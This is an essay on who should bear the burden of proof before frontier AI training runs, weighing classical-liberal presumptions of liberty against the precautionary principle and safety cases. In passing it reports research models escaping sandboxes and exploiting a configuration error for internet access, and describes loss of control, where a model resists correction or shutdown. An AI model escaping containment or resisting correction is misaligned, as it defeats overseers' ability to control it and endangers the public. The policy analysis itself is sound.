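# The presumption of liberty and the duty of AI developers to demonstrate safety

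## What a burden of proof decides about a frontier training run

A burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle a question. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, so a jury that still has a reasonable doubt must acquit. Much of the disagreement over how governments should treat the makers of the most capable AI models is about who should carry this burden. Classical liberals start from a presumption of liberty, under which people may act as they choose until someone shows sufficient reason to restrict them. Others want to reverse the burden, so that a developer may not proceed until it has shown that the risk is acceptable. They draw on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proven a harm. They also draw on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is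 acceptably safe in a stated context.

Suppose a company has the chips, data and money to start a frontier training run next month, meaning the training of a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its critics fear a catastrophe, but because the model does not exist yet, neither they nor the company can show whether it will be dangerous or safe. The decision to start the run or not must therefore be made without proof either way.

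Whoever decides whether a training run can go ahead might stop one that would have been safe (a false alarm) or allow one that causes serious harm (a missed danger). While the facts can't be established, a rule that makes it harder to start a run will produce fewer missed dangers but more false alarms.

The harms in dispute are large. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. A model might help its users produce a biological weapon. It might carry out or assist cyberattacks on systems that whole economies depend on. Or it might pursue ends its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off, which writers on the subject call loss of human control.

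### Acting without an answer

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 1983 account of presumptions closely fits the undecided training run. As Godden and Walton (2007) describe her view in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, a presumption is a rule for people who have to act. It applies when information is missing or conflicting and somebody must still settle a factual question so that matters can proceed. The official or executive who has to sign off on the run is in this position and, unlike a bystander, cannot suspend judgment.

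Such a rule requires the person deciding, given one fact, to proceed as if a second fact were true, unless or until there is sufficient reason to believe otherwise. She calls the last part the "rebuttal clause", as quoted in *Legal argumentation, constitutional interpretation and presumption of constitutionality* (2006). In a criminal court, the first fact is that someone is accused, and the second is that the accused is innocent. For a training run, the first fact is that a company proposes to train a model. The presumption of liberty then requires the official to proceed as if the run were acceptably safe, while a reversed burden requires the official to proceed as if it were not.

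Applying a presumption doesn't require believing the presumed fact. An official who refuses a run under a reversed burden need not think it dangerous, just as a juror who acquits need not think the defendant innocent. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop with whom most modern discussions of presumption begin, insisted that a presumption does not mean "a preponderance of probability" in favour of the thing presumed. So the fact that most past runs went fine may count as evidence towards meeting a reversed burden, but it doesn't refute the burden itself. The case for where to place the burden has to rest on other grounds.

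The need to decide doesn't determine which way to decide, so Ullmann-Margalit held that the direction of a presumption needs its own justification, which may be epistemic (the presumed fact is usually true), moral or procedural. In a review of her collected essays, *Normal Rationality*, Pettigrew describes the presumption of innocence as a society's advance decision about how to break ties. It keeps judges from breaking them haphazardly or unfairly, and it favors the defendant because the society would rather free some guilty people than convict innocent ones. Applying this to AI means deciding, before any particular company presents a plan, whether to risk more false alarms or more missed dangers. That choice depends on how bad each error is as well as how often it happens.

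### Five parts of a burden

People often argue about "the" burden of proof as though it were a single switch. It has at least five parts, and a law or a company policy has to fix all of them:

1. the claim that somebody must show, such as "this run will not cause a catastrophe";
2. who must bring the evidence;
3. how strong the evidence must be, which is the standard of proof;
4. who judges it: the company's own board, an outside auditor, a court, or a federal agency of the kind that some bills before Congress envisage;
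5. what may happen while the question is unsettled, which is the default.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is close, as it did in *Schaffer v. Weast*. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland schoolboy with learning disabilities, claimed that the school district's education plan for him was inadequate. After hearing three days of evidence, an administrative law judge found the case close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, with Brian's needs and the plan unchanged, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief. The statute also set a default through its "stay-put" provision, which keeps a child in the current placement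 during the hearing.

The Court added that very few cases end in such a tie. Before a model is built, though, the evidence about its safety is normally inconclusive. If ties were as rare for frontier training runs as they are in court, the dispute over the burden of proof would matter much less than its participants think.

A developer can also impose a burden of proof on itself. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI had to show, roughly, that the containment would now hold, and training stayed paused by default. OpenAI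 itself supplied the evidence, set the standard, and decided whether the evidence met it.

OpenAI has since made this more regular. Under the process in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage of development. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A classical liberal has no objection to any of this, since the company does it voluntarily. Someone who wants the law to reverse the burden would probably find the fourth part unacceptable, however demanding the other four became.

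### Producing evidence and bearing the risk of losing

The second part of the list combines two burdens that lawyers name separately. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion, or risk of non-persuasion, falls on the side that loses if the evidence is balanced. Here, "burden of proof" alone means the burden of persuasion, as it did in the Supreme Court's opinion in Brian Schaffer's case.

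In a criminal trial, the prosecution starts with both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuading the jury. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Part 2.6 Proof of criminal responsibility* explains that if the prosecution fails to bring evidence that could justify a conviction, the court rules that the defendant has no case to answer. If the prosecution brings enough evidence, it must still persuade the jury of every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

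Defences split the two burdens between the parties. A man who says he struck in self-defence has to point to some evidence for it, which can come from the prosecution's own material. The prosecution must then disprove his claim beyond reasonable doubt. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime* gives prosecutors in England and Wales the same instruction. The defendant does not have to convince the jury, so if it cannot tell whether he acted in self-defence, it must acquit him.

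A legislature could divide the burden of proof in a similar way for AI. It could require developers to run tests and hand over the results, but preserve the presumption of liberty by having the state lose if those results are inconclusive. Alternatively, it could let critics raise a specific danger with a modest amount of evidence and then require the developer to disprove it. The slogan that developers should "demonstrate safety" loosely fits both arrangements, but if the evidence were evenly balanced, the state would lose under the first and the developer under the second.

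### How the standard can outweigh the burden

Two people can agree on who bears the burden of proof but want very different outcomes because they disagree about the standard that must be met. Suppose a judge hears all the evidence about a training run and puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%. The standards below are hypothetical.

| Who bears the burden | What that side must show | The run goes ahead if the probability is | Result at 2% |
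|---|---|---|---|
| State | Catastrophe is more likely than not | 50% or lower | Goes ahead |
| State | The chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 1,000 | below 0.1% | Stops |
| Developer | A safe outcome is more likely than not | below 50% | Goes ahead |
| Developer | The chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 | below 0.1% | Stops |

A developer who bears the burden of proof may still start this run if the standard is low, and a state that bears the burden may still stop it if the standard is very low. The third column therefore matters at least as much as the first for how many runs go ahead.

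The burden is distinct from the standard, although *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* concedes that the line between them is blurry. Its own example shows that they still differ, because the party with the burden loses if neither side introduces any evidence. In the table, the second and fourth rows give the same result for every probability. They differ when the judge cannot arrive at a probability at all, which may well be the case for the run at the start of this section. In that case, the run goes ahead if the burden is on the state but not if it is on the developer.

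Real proposals also put numbers in the claim. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the developer argues that its system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They offer this as an illustration, without claiming that such a case would be sound. The figure gives the level of risk claimed, but somebody would still have to set the standard, which is how confident a reviewer must be that the estimate is right. A very strict risk limit may restrict a developer less than a looser one if the reviewer applying it is easier to convince.

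### What anyone knows at each stage

A frontier run takes months and passes through several stages, and the evidence changes as it goes.

A frontier training run begins with planning and buying computing power. At this point, all the evidence about the new model comes from earlier models, small trial versions, and the trends that connect them. Engineers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills it will have.

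Next, during pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. Engineers save copies along the way, and these are the first versions they can test. The results can mislead, because a model at this stage mostly continues text, and later training can bring out abilities that early tests miss.

In reinforcement learning with tools, the model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Because the model now acts, it can do damage before anyone has finished evaluating it. OpenAI describes alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions, as less certain during training, so it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. But Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that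 the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox, and the September pause followed a similar failure.

Internal deployment comes next, when the developer uses the model inside the company, before or without public release. Employees give it practical work, and the company learns how it behaves on tasks that no test designer thought of. The model may also gain access to valuable code and systems. Public release is the last stage, when the developer has more evidence than at any earlier stage and soon gets more from outside users, some of them malicious. Release also makes mistakes harder to reverse, especially if anyone can download the model.

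Proposals differ over when in the process developers should bear the burden. Buhl and colleagues take deployment as their main example, though they think a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats full safety cases as a goal to build towards. By that checkpoint, the developer has a model to test and has already spent a great deal on it. A checkpoint at the planning stage would come before the model exists and before that money is spent. The developer could then prove almost nothing about the finished model, and could at most show that its containment, tests and stopping points would cope with whatever the run was likely to produce.

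### The two positions

Ordinary legal practice does not settle who should carry the burden. Courts usually place it on the side that wants to change the status quo, but here both sides do, since the regulator wants to forbid something that is now lawful and the developer wants to create something new. Whately noticed the same conflict in an example that Godden and Walton quote. A reformer who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, and replies that every restriction is "in itself an evil", so its defenders must prove it necessary.

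The strongest case for the presumption of liberty begins with the claim that a company training a model on its own machines has not yet wronged anyone, and that free people do not need permission to act. The list of imaginable harms is endless, so no developer could disprove them all, a point central to the philosopher Anthony de Jasay's argument. Whoever judged the proof could therefore stop anything, and the people who would have gained from the models never built would not know what they had lost.

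Supporters of the reversed burden reply that the people who would die in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk. The developer chose to build the system and knows more about it than anyone else. It can also start the run later if the delay proves to be a mistake, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. They conclude that the developer should not start until it can give convincing reasons to think the risk is acceptable.

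## The presumption of liberty and the arguments for it

John Locke wrote in 1689 that people are naturally free to act as they think fit "without asking leave" of anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) lists later liberals who agreed, from John Stuart Mill to the twentieth-century philosophers Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and John Rawls. Locke limited this freedom by a law of nature that forbids people to harm one another.

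Mill turned the idea into a rule about the burden of proof. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he noted that someone who accuses a man of murder has to prove it, and that people who believe the siege of Troy took place must produce their evidence before doubters need to reply. Likewise, he wrote, in practical matters "the burthen of proof is supposed to be with those who are ...". He was attacking the laws that subordinated women, and he argued that anyone who would deny women a freedom allowed to men faced a "double presumption", because they opposed liberty and also favoured one group over another. He thought they should have to give the "strictest proof", and complained that nobody would hold them to it. A law that treated every AI developer alike would face only the presumption in favour of liberty, so Mill's very high standard wouldn't automatically apply.

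According to Feinberg, legislators who can either impose a duty or leave people free should leave them free, other things being equal. Benn imagined Alan splitting pebbles on a public beach when Betty asks him to justify himself. Alan owes her no justification, because he has done nothing that calls for one. But if Betty handcuffs him or takes the pebbles away, he can demand that she justify herself, and it's no answer for her to say that he never justified splitting pebbles. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, who built much of his political theory on this example, held that nobody has a standing duty to justify what they do, and that anyone who interferes with another person's action must justify the interference.

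None of these writers thought the presumption was absolute. In a passage quoted on the libertarian blog Samizdata (2014), a baker needs nobody's permission to bake, but the neighbours may stop the baking if the sparks would burn down their homes. De Jasay likewise accepted a high enough probability of significant harm as a reason to prohibit an act. So critics of a training run can rebut the presumption by showing a high enough risk of harm, without waiting for the harm to happen.

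The philosopher Nicholas Capaldi, in Liberty Fund's *Dine at the Table of Liberty, Whine, or Resign* (2018), requires anyone who would limit liberty to show that the action they want to restrict is harmful and that restricting it will not cause even more harm. By this test, a regulator who wanted to stop a frontier training run would also have to forecast what would happen without it. A less careful company might reach the same capability first, or patients might wait longer for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

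### Nobody has natural authority over anyone else

One argument for the presumption begins with moral equality. Paul Meany (2026), in *Liberty Does Not Require Permission*, an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts it in two sentences. It can be spelled out as follows:

1. No adult has natural authority over another.
2. Someone who forcibly stops another person from acting claims authority over that person.
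3. Officials are people too, so they have no natural authority either.
4. Authority that nobody has by nature needs a justification.
5. An official who wants to stop a peaceful act must therefore justify stopping it, and until then the person may go ahead.

The argument depends heavily on Alan's activity being "peaceful", and his pebbles put nobody at risk. If splinters were flying into Betty's eyes, she would already have a justification for grabbing his hands, and moral equality would support her, because Alan has no natural authority to endanger her. Similarly, a company whose training run might kill people who never agreed to it has no more authority over those people than an official has over the company.

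Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern defence of a state that does little more than protect people's rights, discusses this problem at length. Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He asked why the law should not permit any crossing so long as the offender pays full compensation. Part of his answer was that if anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it, people would live in fear of broken arms even if the payment always came, and nobody would compensate those who were afraid but never attacked. The law may therefore prohibit some acts outright. But it can't sensibly prohibit every crossing without consent, because consent is sometimes impossible or too expensive to obtain, as with accidents.

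Nozick found it much harder to deal with acts that only *risk* crossing a boundary. Almost everything people do puts somebody at slightly greater risk, so if every added risk violated someone's rights, hardly any act would be lawful. If only risks above a certain probability violate rights, somebody has to specify the threshold. Nozick suggested that it might be lower for more severe harms, but he doubted that anyone could derive it in a principled way from a theory of natural rights.

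Nozick also considered letting people impose risks if they compensated whoever got hurt, but some would be unable to pay. He recognized that banning people from imposing risks they could not cover would fit poorly with a presumption in favour of liberty, yet he could not see why people should be free to impose such risks. Training frontier AI models is one of these hard cases, because few companies could pay for a disaster that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and none could compensate the people it killed.

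Nozick did think that a person who is stopped from doing something risky may be owed compensation. His example is a driver with epilepsy. Others may keep him off the road because he might have a seizure, even though he might have driven for years without hurting anyone. But driving is a normal part of life, and losing it leaves him worse off than others in his society. Since they gain safety by putting him at a disadvantage, they must make up for it, for instance by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to a man they prevented from playing Russian roulette on a stranger, because he would lose nothing that people ordinarily have.

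A company barred from a frontier training run fits neither example well. It might lose its whole business, but it would not lose anything that most people or firms enjoy, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Its claim to compensation under Nozick's principle therefore looks weak. Not everyone accepts the principle, either. Nozick relied on it to justify the state, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step.

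Moral equality therefore counts equally against stopping a harmless run and starting a dangerous one. It doesn't determine who should lose when nobody can tell whether a run will be dangerous. Someone who accepts the argument could still divide the burden of proof as the law of self-defence does, requiring the developer to answer only after critics have produced some evidence of a serious risk.

A large company may not have the same claim as Alan. In *Presumptions Versus Good Ideas*, de Jasay objected to legal limits on executives' pay. He argued that executives work for the corporation and hence for its owners, so a third party who overrules their contract violates the presumption of freedom. He would accept rules that help shareholders control what executives earn, such as a high quorum for approving bonuses. On this view, the company has no liberty of its own, and a ban on its training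 run restricts the shareholders' freedom to use what they own.

That gives the company a claim, though a weaker one than Alan's. Because of limited liability, shareholders can usually lose only what they invested, however much damage their company does. Alan has no such protection if he injures somebody. Some libertarians think companies could create limited liability by contract, without help from the state, but the strangers a model might harm have signed no contract with its developer.

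### De Jasay's argument from proof

De Jasay wanted the presumption to follow from logic rather than from how much people value liberty, because they also value security and equality and will give up some liberty to get them. He complained in *Liberalism, Loose or Strict* (2005) that Mill's harm principle, which permits coercion only to prevent harm to others, had protected less and less liberty as people widened the meaning of "harm".

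De Jasay's paper *Freedom from a Mainly Logical Perspective*, reprinted in part by the Swedish blog Ordning och anarki (2011), makes the argument with two examples. In one, a bag supposedly holds only white marbles, and a challenger says that some are black. The challenger could prove this by drawing handfuls until a black marble appeared, and the other side could disprove it by emptying the bag. Since both methods are feasible, de Jasay would put the burden on whichever side can check with less effort.

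In the other example, somebody proposes to feed a huge haystack to priceless racehorses, and a challenger says that there's a needle in it. To disprove this, the proposer would have to examine a practically endless number of wisps. The challenger needs to find only one needle and may know where to look. De Jasay would therefore put the burden on the challenger, and he thought that every dispute over whether someone may do something has the same form:

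1. The possible objections to an act are numberless.
2. The person who wants to act can refute any particular objection but can never show that none is left.
3. A challenger who has a good objection can verify it.
4. It makes no sense to demand a proof that is logically impossible.
5. So the challenger must bear the burden of proof, and the act is free until the challenger meets it.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who demands proof that no harm will ever follow. Sheldon Richman used it that way in FEE's *Liberty and Political Obedience* (2007), setting de Jasay's presumption against a precautionary principle that forbids everything not yet proved "100 percent safe". Neither AI developers nor people in ordinary trades such as baking could meet that demand.

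But a reversed burden can be much lighter. A law could require the developer to show that the risk of listed harms is below a stated level in a stated setting, which is a bounded claim that evidence can support. Suppose the developer claims that a model, used in one way, fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so about 3,000 tests without a failure would support the claim at 95% confidence.

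By the same calculation, showing that a failure rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the way people later use the model, and the model would have to behave the same way when it isn't being tested. For very low probabilities, the developer would also need other evidence, such as evidence that its containment would hold even if the model misbehaved. Before the training run begins, there is no model to test. These practical difficulties can make a bounded claim hard to support, but they don't establish the logical difficulty that de Jasay's argument requires.

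De Jasay could answer that the list of harms recreates the haystack problem. If a reviewer can add a new harm every time the developer deals with the last one, the developer will never finish. This is a serious objection to a law with an open-ended list. A legislature could meet it by fixing the list before anyone applies and requiring whoever wants to add a harm to justify the addition. But then nobody would have to look for dangers missing from the list, even though one of them might be the most important.

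It's also doubtful that an impossible burden of proof entitles anyone to act. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but a reversed burden makes proof a condition of going ahead, not a duty. A pilot who has had an unexplained blackout may be unable to prove that he won't have another, but that doesn't oblige the airline to let him fly. De Jasay could fairly reply that a condition nobody can meet amounts to a ban. A ban on all conduct would be absurd, but we can't tell by logic alone whether a ban on one kind of conduct is wise.

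De Jasay's claim that a challenger can verify a good objection is hard to apply to AI. The baker's neighbours can point to other houses that sparks have burned down. No AI model has yet killed tens of thousands of people, and only the disaster itself would prove conclusively that one could. In advance, critics can verify only smaller facts that make a disaster more likely, such as the sandbox escape that came before one of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026. Containment failed once, which is a reason to worry about a more capable model, but this falls far short of verifying that such a model could cause a catastrophe.

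Critics and developers therefore end up arguing over whether the same probability is above some acceptable level. Neither side can win by producing a single needle, so the dispute is more like the one about the marbles, in which de Jasay himself would put the burden on whoever can check more easily. When the model is on the developer's own computers, that will often be the developer.

De Jasay also admitted that his reasoning could support the opposite presumption. In *Permission, Prohibition, Presumption* (2003), Jacqueline wants to do something that is missing from a list of permitted acts, and Digby says that it must be forbidden. To prove his case, Digby would have to refute the endless reasons she might give for permission, while Jacqueline needs to establish only one. So the burden of proof falls on Jacqueline under a system of permissions and on Digby under a system of prohibitions.

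De Jasay found this symmetry "almost awesome". He resolved it by arguing that a system of permissions makes sense only if every act was forbidden to begin with, and nobody has forbidden every act. This is a good answer to a government that would forbid everything it had not approved, but a weak one to a legislature that forbids only unapproved frontier training runs.

The presumption would still apply to the legislature, which would have to justify passing such a law. Once it had done so, the burden in each case could fall on the developer. A person could accept the presumption of liberty as a rule for making laws and still support a law that reverses the burden for one dangerous activity. Classical liberals have taken similar positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century endorsed the licensing of professionals,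 along with health, safety and fire regulations.

### Evidence that exists only after someone tries

The argument from discovery holds that people can learn some facts about a new activity, including how dangerous it is, only by doing it. If officials demand those facts before they permit the activity, nobody will learn them. Society then loses both the activity and the knowledge that might have shown it to be safe. Meany accuses officials of asking for evidence about "experiments whose evidence can exist only after they have been attempted". He borrows the idea of "experiments in living" from Mill, who thought that people often can't know the value of a way of life until someone has lived it.

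This argument applies especially well to frontier training. Engineers are poor at predicting which skills a larger model will have, and some safety methods can be properly tested only on a model capable enough to need them. A strict rule at the planning stage might therefore prevent the developer from ever producing the evidence the rule requires.

The argument works best when a failed experiment harms the person who chose to try it. Someone who tries an unusual way of life mostly risks their own happiness, and Meany writes of people who learn by "living with the consequences" of their choices. A developer's failed experiment could harm strangers. People can also learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can still change course. They can do that after a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but they may not be able to after a model escapes human control.

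How much the developer must risk in order to learn also matters. It can train a smaller model first, test saved copies during pretraining, and withhold tools from the model until it has attacked its own containment and repaired the weak points. Each step produces evidence before the developer takes a more dangerous one. The need for discovery is therefore a good reason to permit the next reversible step, but a weaker reason to permit the whole run in advance. Defenders of the presumption can reply that some abilities appear only at larger scale, so someone will eventually have to train a larger model without knowing what it can do if anyone is to find out.

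### Is liberty the default at all?

Some philosophers doubt that liberty has any special claim to be the starting point. In *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman (2024) attack Benn's beach scene and the use that Gaus and his followers made of it. They argue that Alan's freedom prevails because nothing else is at stake on the beach, so the scene shows, at best, the trivial point that there will be a presumption in favour of any moral concern if a story makes it the only relevant one.

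It's easy to construct a rival story in which a passer-by could spare a stranger a great deal of pain without burdening anyone. The passer-by would need a good reason to refuse, but few people would conclude that all of politics should rest on a presumption against pain. Rawls himself accepted the presumption of liberty, but for income and wealth his default was an equal distribution, and he thought that inequalities were just only if they did the most for the worst-off. A dispute about a frontier run involves both the developer's freedom and other people's safety, so a story in which only one of them matters doesn't show which should take priority.

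Gaus also looked for experimental support. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, he and Nichols report experiments in which people learned moral rules and then had to decide about acts that the rules did not cover. People who had learned prohibitions tended to infer that they were free to do anything else, while those who had learned permissions tended to infer that everything else was forbidden. Brennan and Freiman deny that these experiments show the near-universal agreement that Gaus needed. The result for permissions seems to support them, because it suggests that people's default depends on the kind of rules they have been taught, much as it did for Jacqueline and Digby.

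The best reply comes from Brennan's own earlier work. In a 2016 essay quoted in the blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he wrote that "day-to-day morality is libertarian". People ordinarily presume that others may live as they see fit without asking permission or explaining themselves. This defence draws on many everyday judgments about neighbours and strangers, so it doesn't depend on any single thought experiment. It is weaker when applied to AI because those judgments are about ordinary acts. Most people presume that a man may paint his house any colour he likes, but not that he may store explosives in the cellar, and people disagree about which of these a frontier training run resembles.

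The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, in Liberty Fund's *Finding Fault with the Default Theory*, goes further and denies that liberty is a natural default. He was responding to Capaldi, who had conceded that nobody can define liberty precisely without relying on a contestable theology or metaphysics. Kukathas argues that, if so, an official can always deny that a measure curtails liberty, and the defender of liberty has no agreed definition to answer with.

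On Isaiah Berlin's definition, people are unfree when others deliberately prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do, so a ban makes an AI developer less free. On the older republican definition, which Philip Pettit revived, people are unfree when they are subject to someone else's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it. A public whose safety depends on one company's private judgment may then be unfree, and so may a company whose business depends on the whim of a licensing official.

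Even people who agreed on a definition could choose another default, such as peace, stability or justice. Thomas Hobbes put peace first, so he made obedience to the law the default and left people free where the law set no rule. Someone who puts security first today could use the same reasoning to reverse the burden of proof. Kukathas also doubts that any society really treats liberty as the default. He points out that American authorities routinely confiscate property and leave its owners to prove that they owe no tax.

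Capaldi defends the default on historical grounds, tracing it to practices that evolved in English law. He argues that anyone who proposes a different default must rely on a theology or metaphysics that is just as contestable. The economist Daniel Klein gives the better answer in Liberty Fund's *Operose Machines 'R' Us* (2018). He grants that the liberty principle has exceptions, gives no guidance on some questions, is sometimes ambiguous, and lacks a foundation. He would still keep it as a maxim that holds "by and large", because every political outlook may have such weaknesses and he thinks it sensible to choose the least bad. In *On Hume on Liberty, and on Liberty* (2018), Kukathas called Klein's understanding of liberty implausible.

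Klein's maxim is easier to defend than a natural default but gives a developer less protection. A rule that holds by and large is a good guide to the thousands of new products companies launch each year, but a less reliable one to a rare activity with extreme stakes, where one would expect to find the exceptions.

### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has applied the presumption to technology under the name "permissionless innovation", the view that the law should generally allow people to experiment with new technologies and business models by default. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he extends this view to AI, relying mainly on the argument from discovery. Engineers improve their designs by finding out how they fail, and rules that forbid trial and error in advance prevent that learning. Such rules can also miss real dangers, because officials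 can't write a rule against a failure that nobody has imagined. Thierer cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people who must know the outcome before they act can never act.

Thierer would keep AI subject to the law but rely mostly on remedies that apply after something has gone wrong, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection. He would require critics who want more than that to prove their case with a risk analysis, not just describe a hypothetical danger. The analysis would have to count what people would lose if the technology never arrived.

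However, he considers the most extreme precautionary controls appropriate when the possible harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He applies this exception to autonomous weapons and suggests that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may also qualify. For these cases, he calls the precautionary principle "the right default".

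How much the exception covers depends on whether the "or" in its list means that a harm needs only one of the listed features. If one is enough, a frontier run with a 2% chance of catastrophe could fall under the exception, since the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, but it would fall outside if the harm must also be highly probable. Thierer's examples don't resolve this, because he thinks those uses are already clearly dangerous. He was writing in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, and his main point was that the vast majority of AI technologies are nothing like a ticking time bomb. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that a training run at the limit of known capabilities belongs with the majority.

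Meany's August 2026 essay restates the presumption without discussing AI or creating a special category for catastrophic technologies. Meany objects even to asking whether people should be "allowed" to start a business, because the word implies that they are requesting a privilege. He also doesn't want officials to rank freedoms by importance, so a seller of fidget spinners should get the same initial protection as the author of a scholarly book. This is an argument against a law that restricts AI research because officials think it frivolous, but it has less force against a law that singles out frontier training runs because they may be dangerous. Such a law ranks risks and can let the people who pursue an activity judge its worth.

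Meany accepts that the presumption can be overcome. Whoever uses power must give a "decisive account" of why it is justified, and more severe interference requires a stronger account. A duty to test a model and report the results interferes with a developer much less than a ban on training it, so it should need less justification. A ban at the planning stage would need a very strong justification, when nobody can say much about the finished model. It could pass Meany's test only if a modest probability of catastrophe can itself be a decisive reason, and he does not say whether it can.

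## The precautionary principle and Sunstein's critique of it

The precautionary principle goes back at least to German environmental laws of the 1970s, according to *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002). Asbestos shows why the principle appealed to people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

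### Three rules with one name

At least three different rules go by this name, and people who argue about "the" precautionary principle often have different ones in mind.

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The declaration doesn't tell them which measures to take. Sandin and colleagues call this version argumentative because it only rules out one bad argument, that governments should do nothing because the harm hasn't been proved. A classical liberal could accept the Rio rule for AI, since critics of a training run would still bear the burden of proof. But the developer couldn't defeat them just by pointing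 out that they weren't certain.

Other versions of the principle require some protective measure whenever a threat is grave enough and there is enough evidence for it. Sandin and colleagues call these versions prescriptive and consider them different in kind from the Rio rule, since the Rio rule only prohibits a bad argument for inaction, and a government can comply with it and still do nothing.

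The third rule moves the burden of proof. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their Wingspread Statement calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even if some causes and effects aren't fully established. It adds that the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should bear the burden of proof. For AI, this is the reversed burden, which would fall on the developer. The statement doesn't specify a standard of proof, so a developer would know that it fails if the evidence is evenly balanced, but not how much more evidence it needs to succeed.

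A legislature can adopt any of these rules without the others. For example, it could order every developer to train models on sealed computers and still require the state to prove that a particular training run is dangerous before stopping it.

### What triggers a precaution

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in all versions of the principle. A damage condition states how bad the possible harm must be. A knowledge condition states how much evidence there must be that the activity could cause it. If an activity meets both conditions, the principle calls for a remedy. Here are two ways to fill in this structure for a frontier training run:

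| Part | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | The model could cause tens of thousands of deaths | The model could harm somebody's health |
| Knowledge condition | Earlier models have shown much of the ability this would take | Nobody can rule it out |
| Remedy | The developer strengthens containment and stops for tests at fixed points | Nobody trains the model |

The broad version would forbid almost any software, while the narrow one resembles what OpenAI says it already does voluntarily. Someone who worries about human extinction might combine the two, choosing a damage condition that only the worst harms meet but a knowledge condition that almost any evidence meets. Manson criticized such mixed principles because, if the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy, somebody can usually describe a way the remedy could cause a catastrophe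 too.

Much of the dispute about AI is over the knowledge condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's version of the principle, which calls for reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible in his sense if there are scientific arguments for it, for instance because it has precedents or resembles something people already understand. It need not be probable. Loss of human control over an AI model might pass this test. Models have escaped from sandboxes, so there is a precedent for one step, though not for the later steps that would make it a catastrophe.

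Officials could also build caution into how they read the evidence. Suppose one set of tests suggests that a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and another suggests that it couldn't. The philosopher Hans Jonas recommended giving more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Holm objected that people who always discount reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. One reply is that scientists try to find the truth while regulators try to prevent harm, so the two may use different standards of evidence, and a regulator could act on the worrying result without believing it.

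### The Hawaii bill

In January 2024, a Democratic state senator in Hawaii proposed moving the burden of proof to AI companies. The Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defined the precautionary principle to mean that the government must take preventive action in the face of uncertainty; that anyone who wants to introduce an innovation must show that it does not cause harm; and that the state must regulate any activity that poses a "substantial possible risk" to the environment or to people's health or safety, even on speculative evidence. The bill would have required anyone deploying an AI product in Hawaii to first give a new state office "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety".

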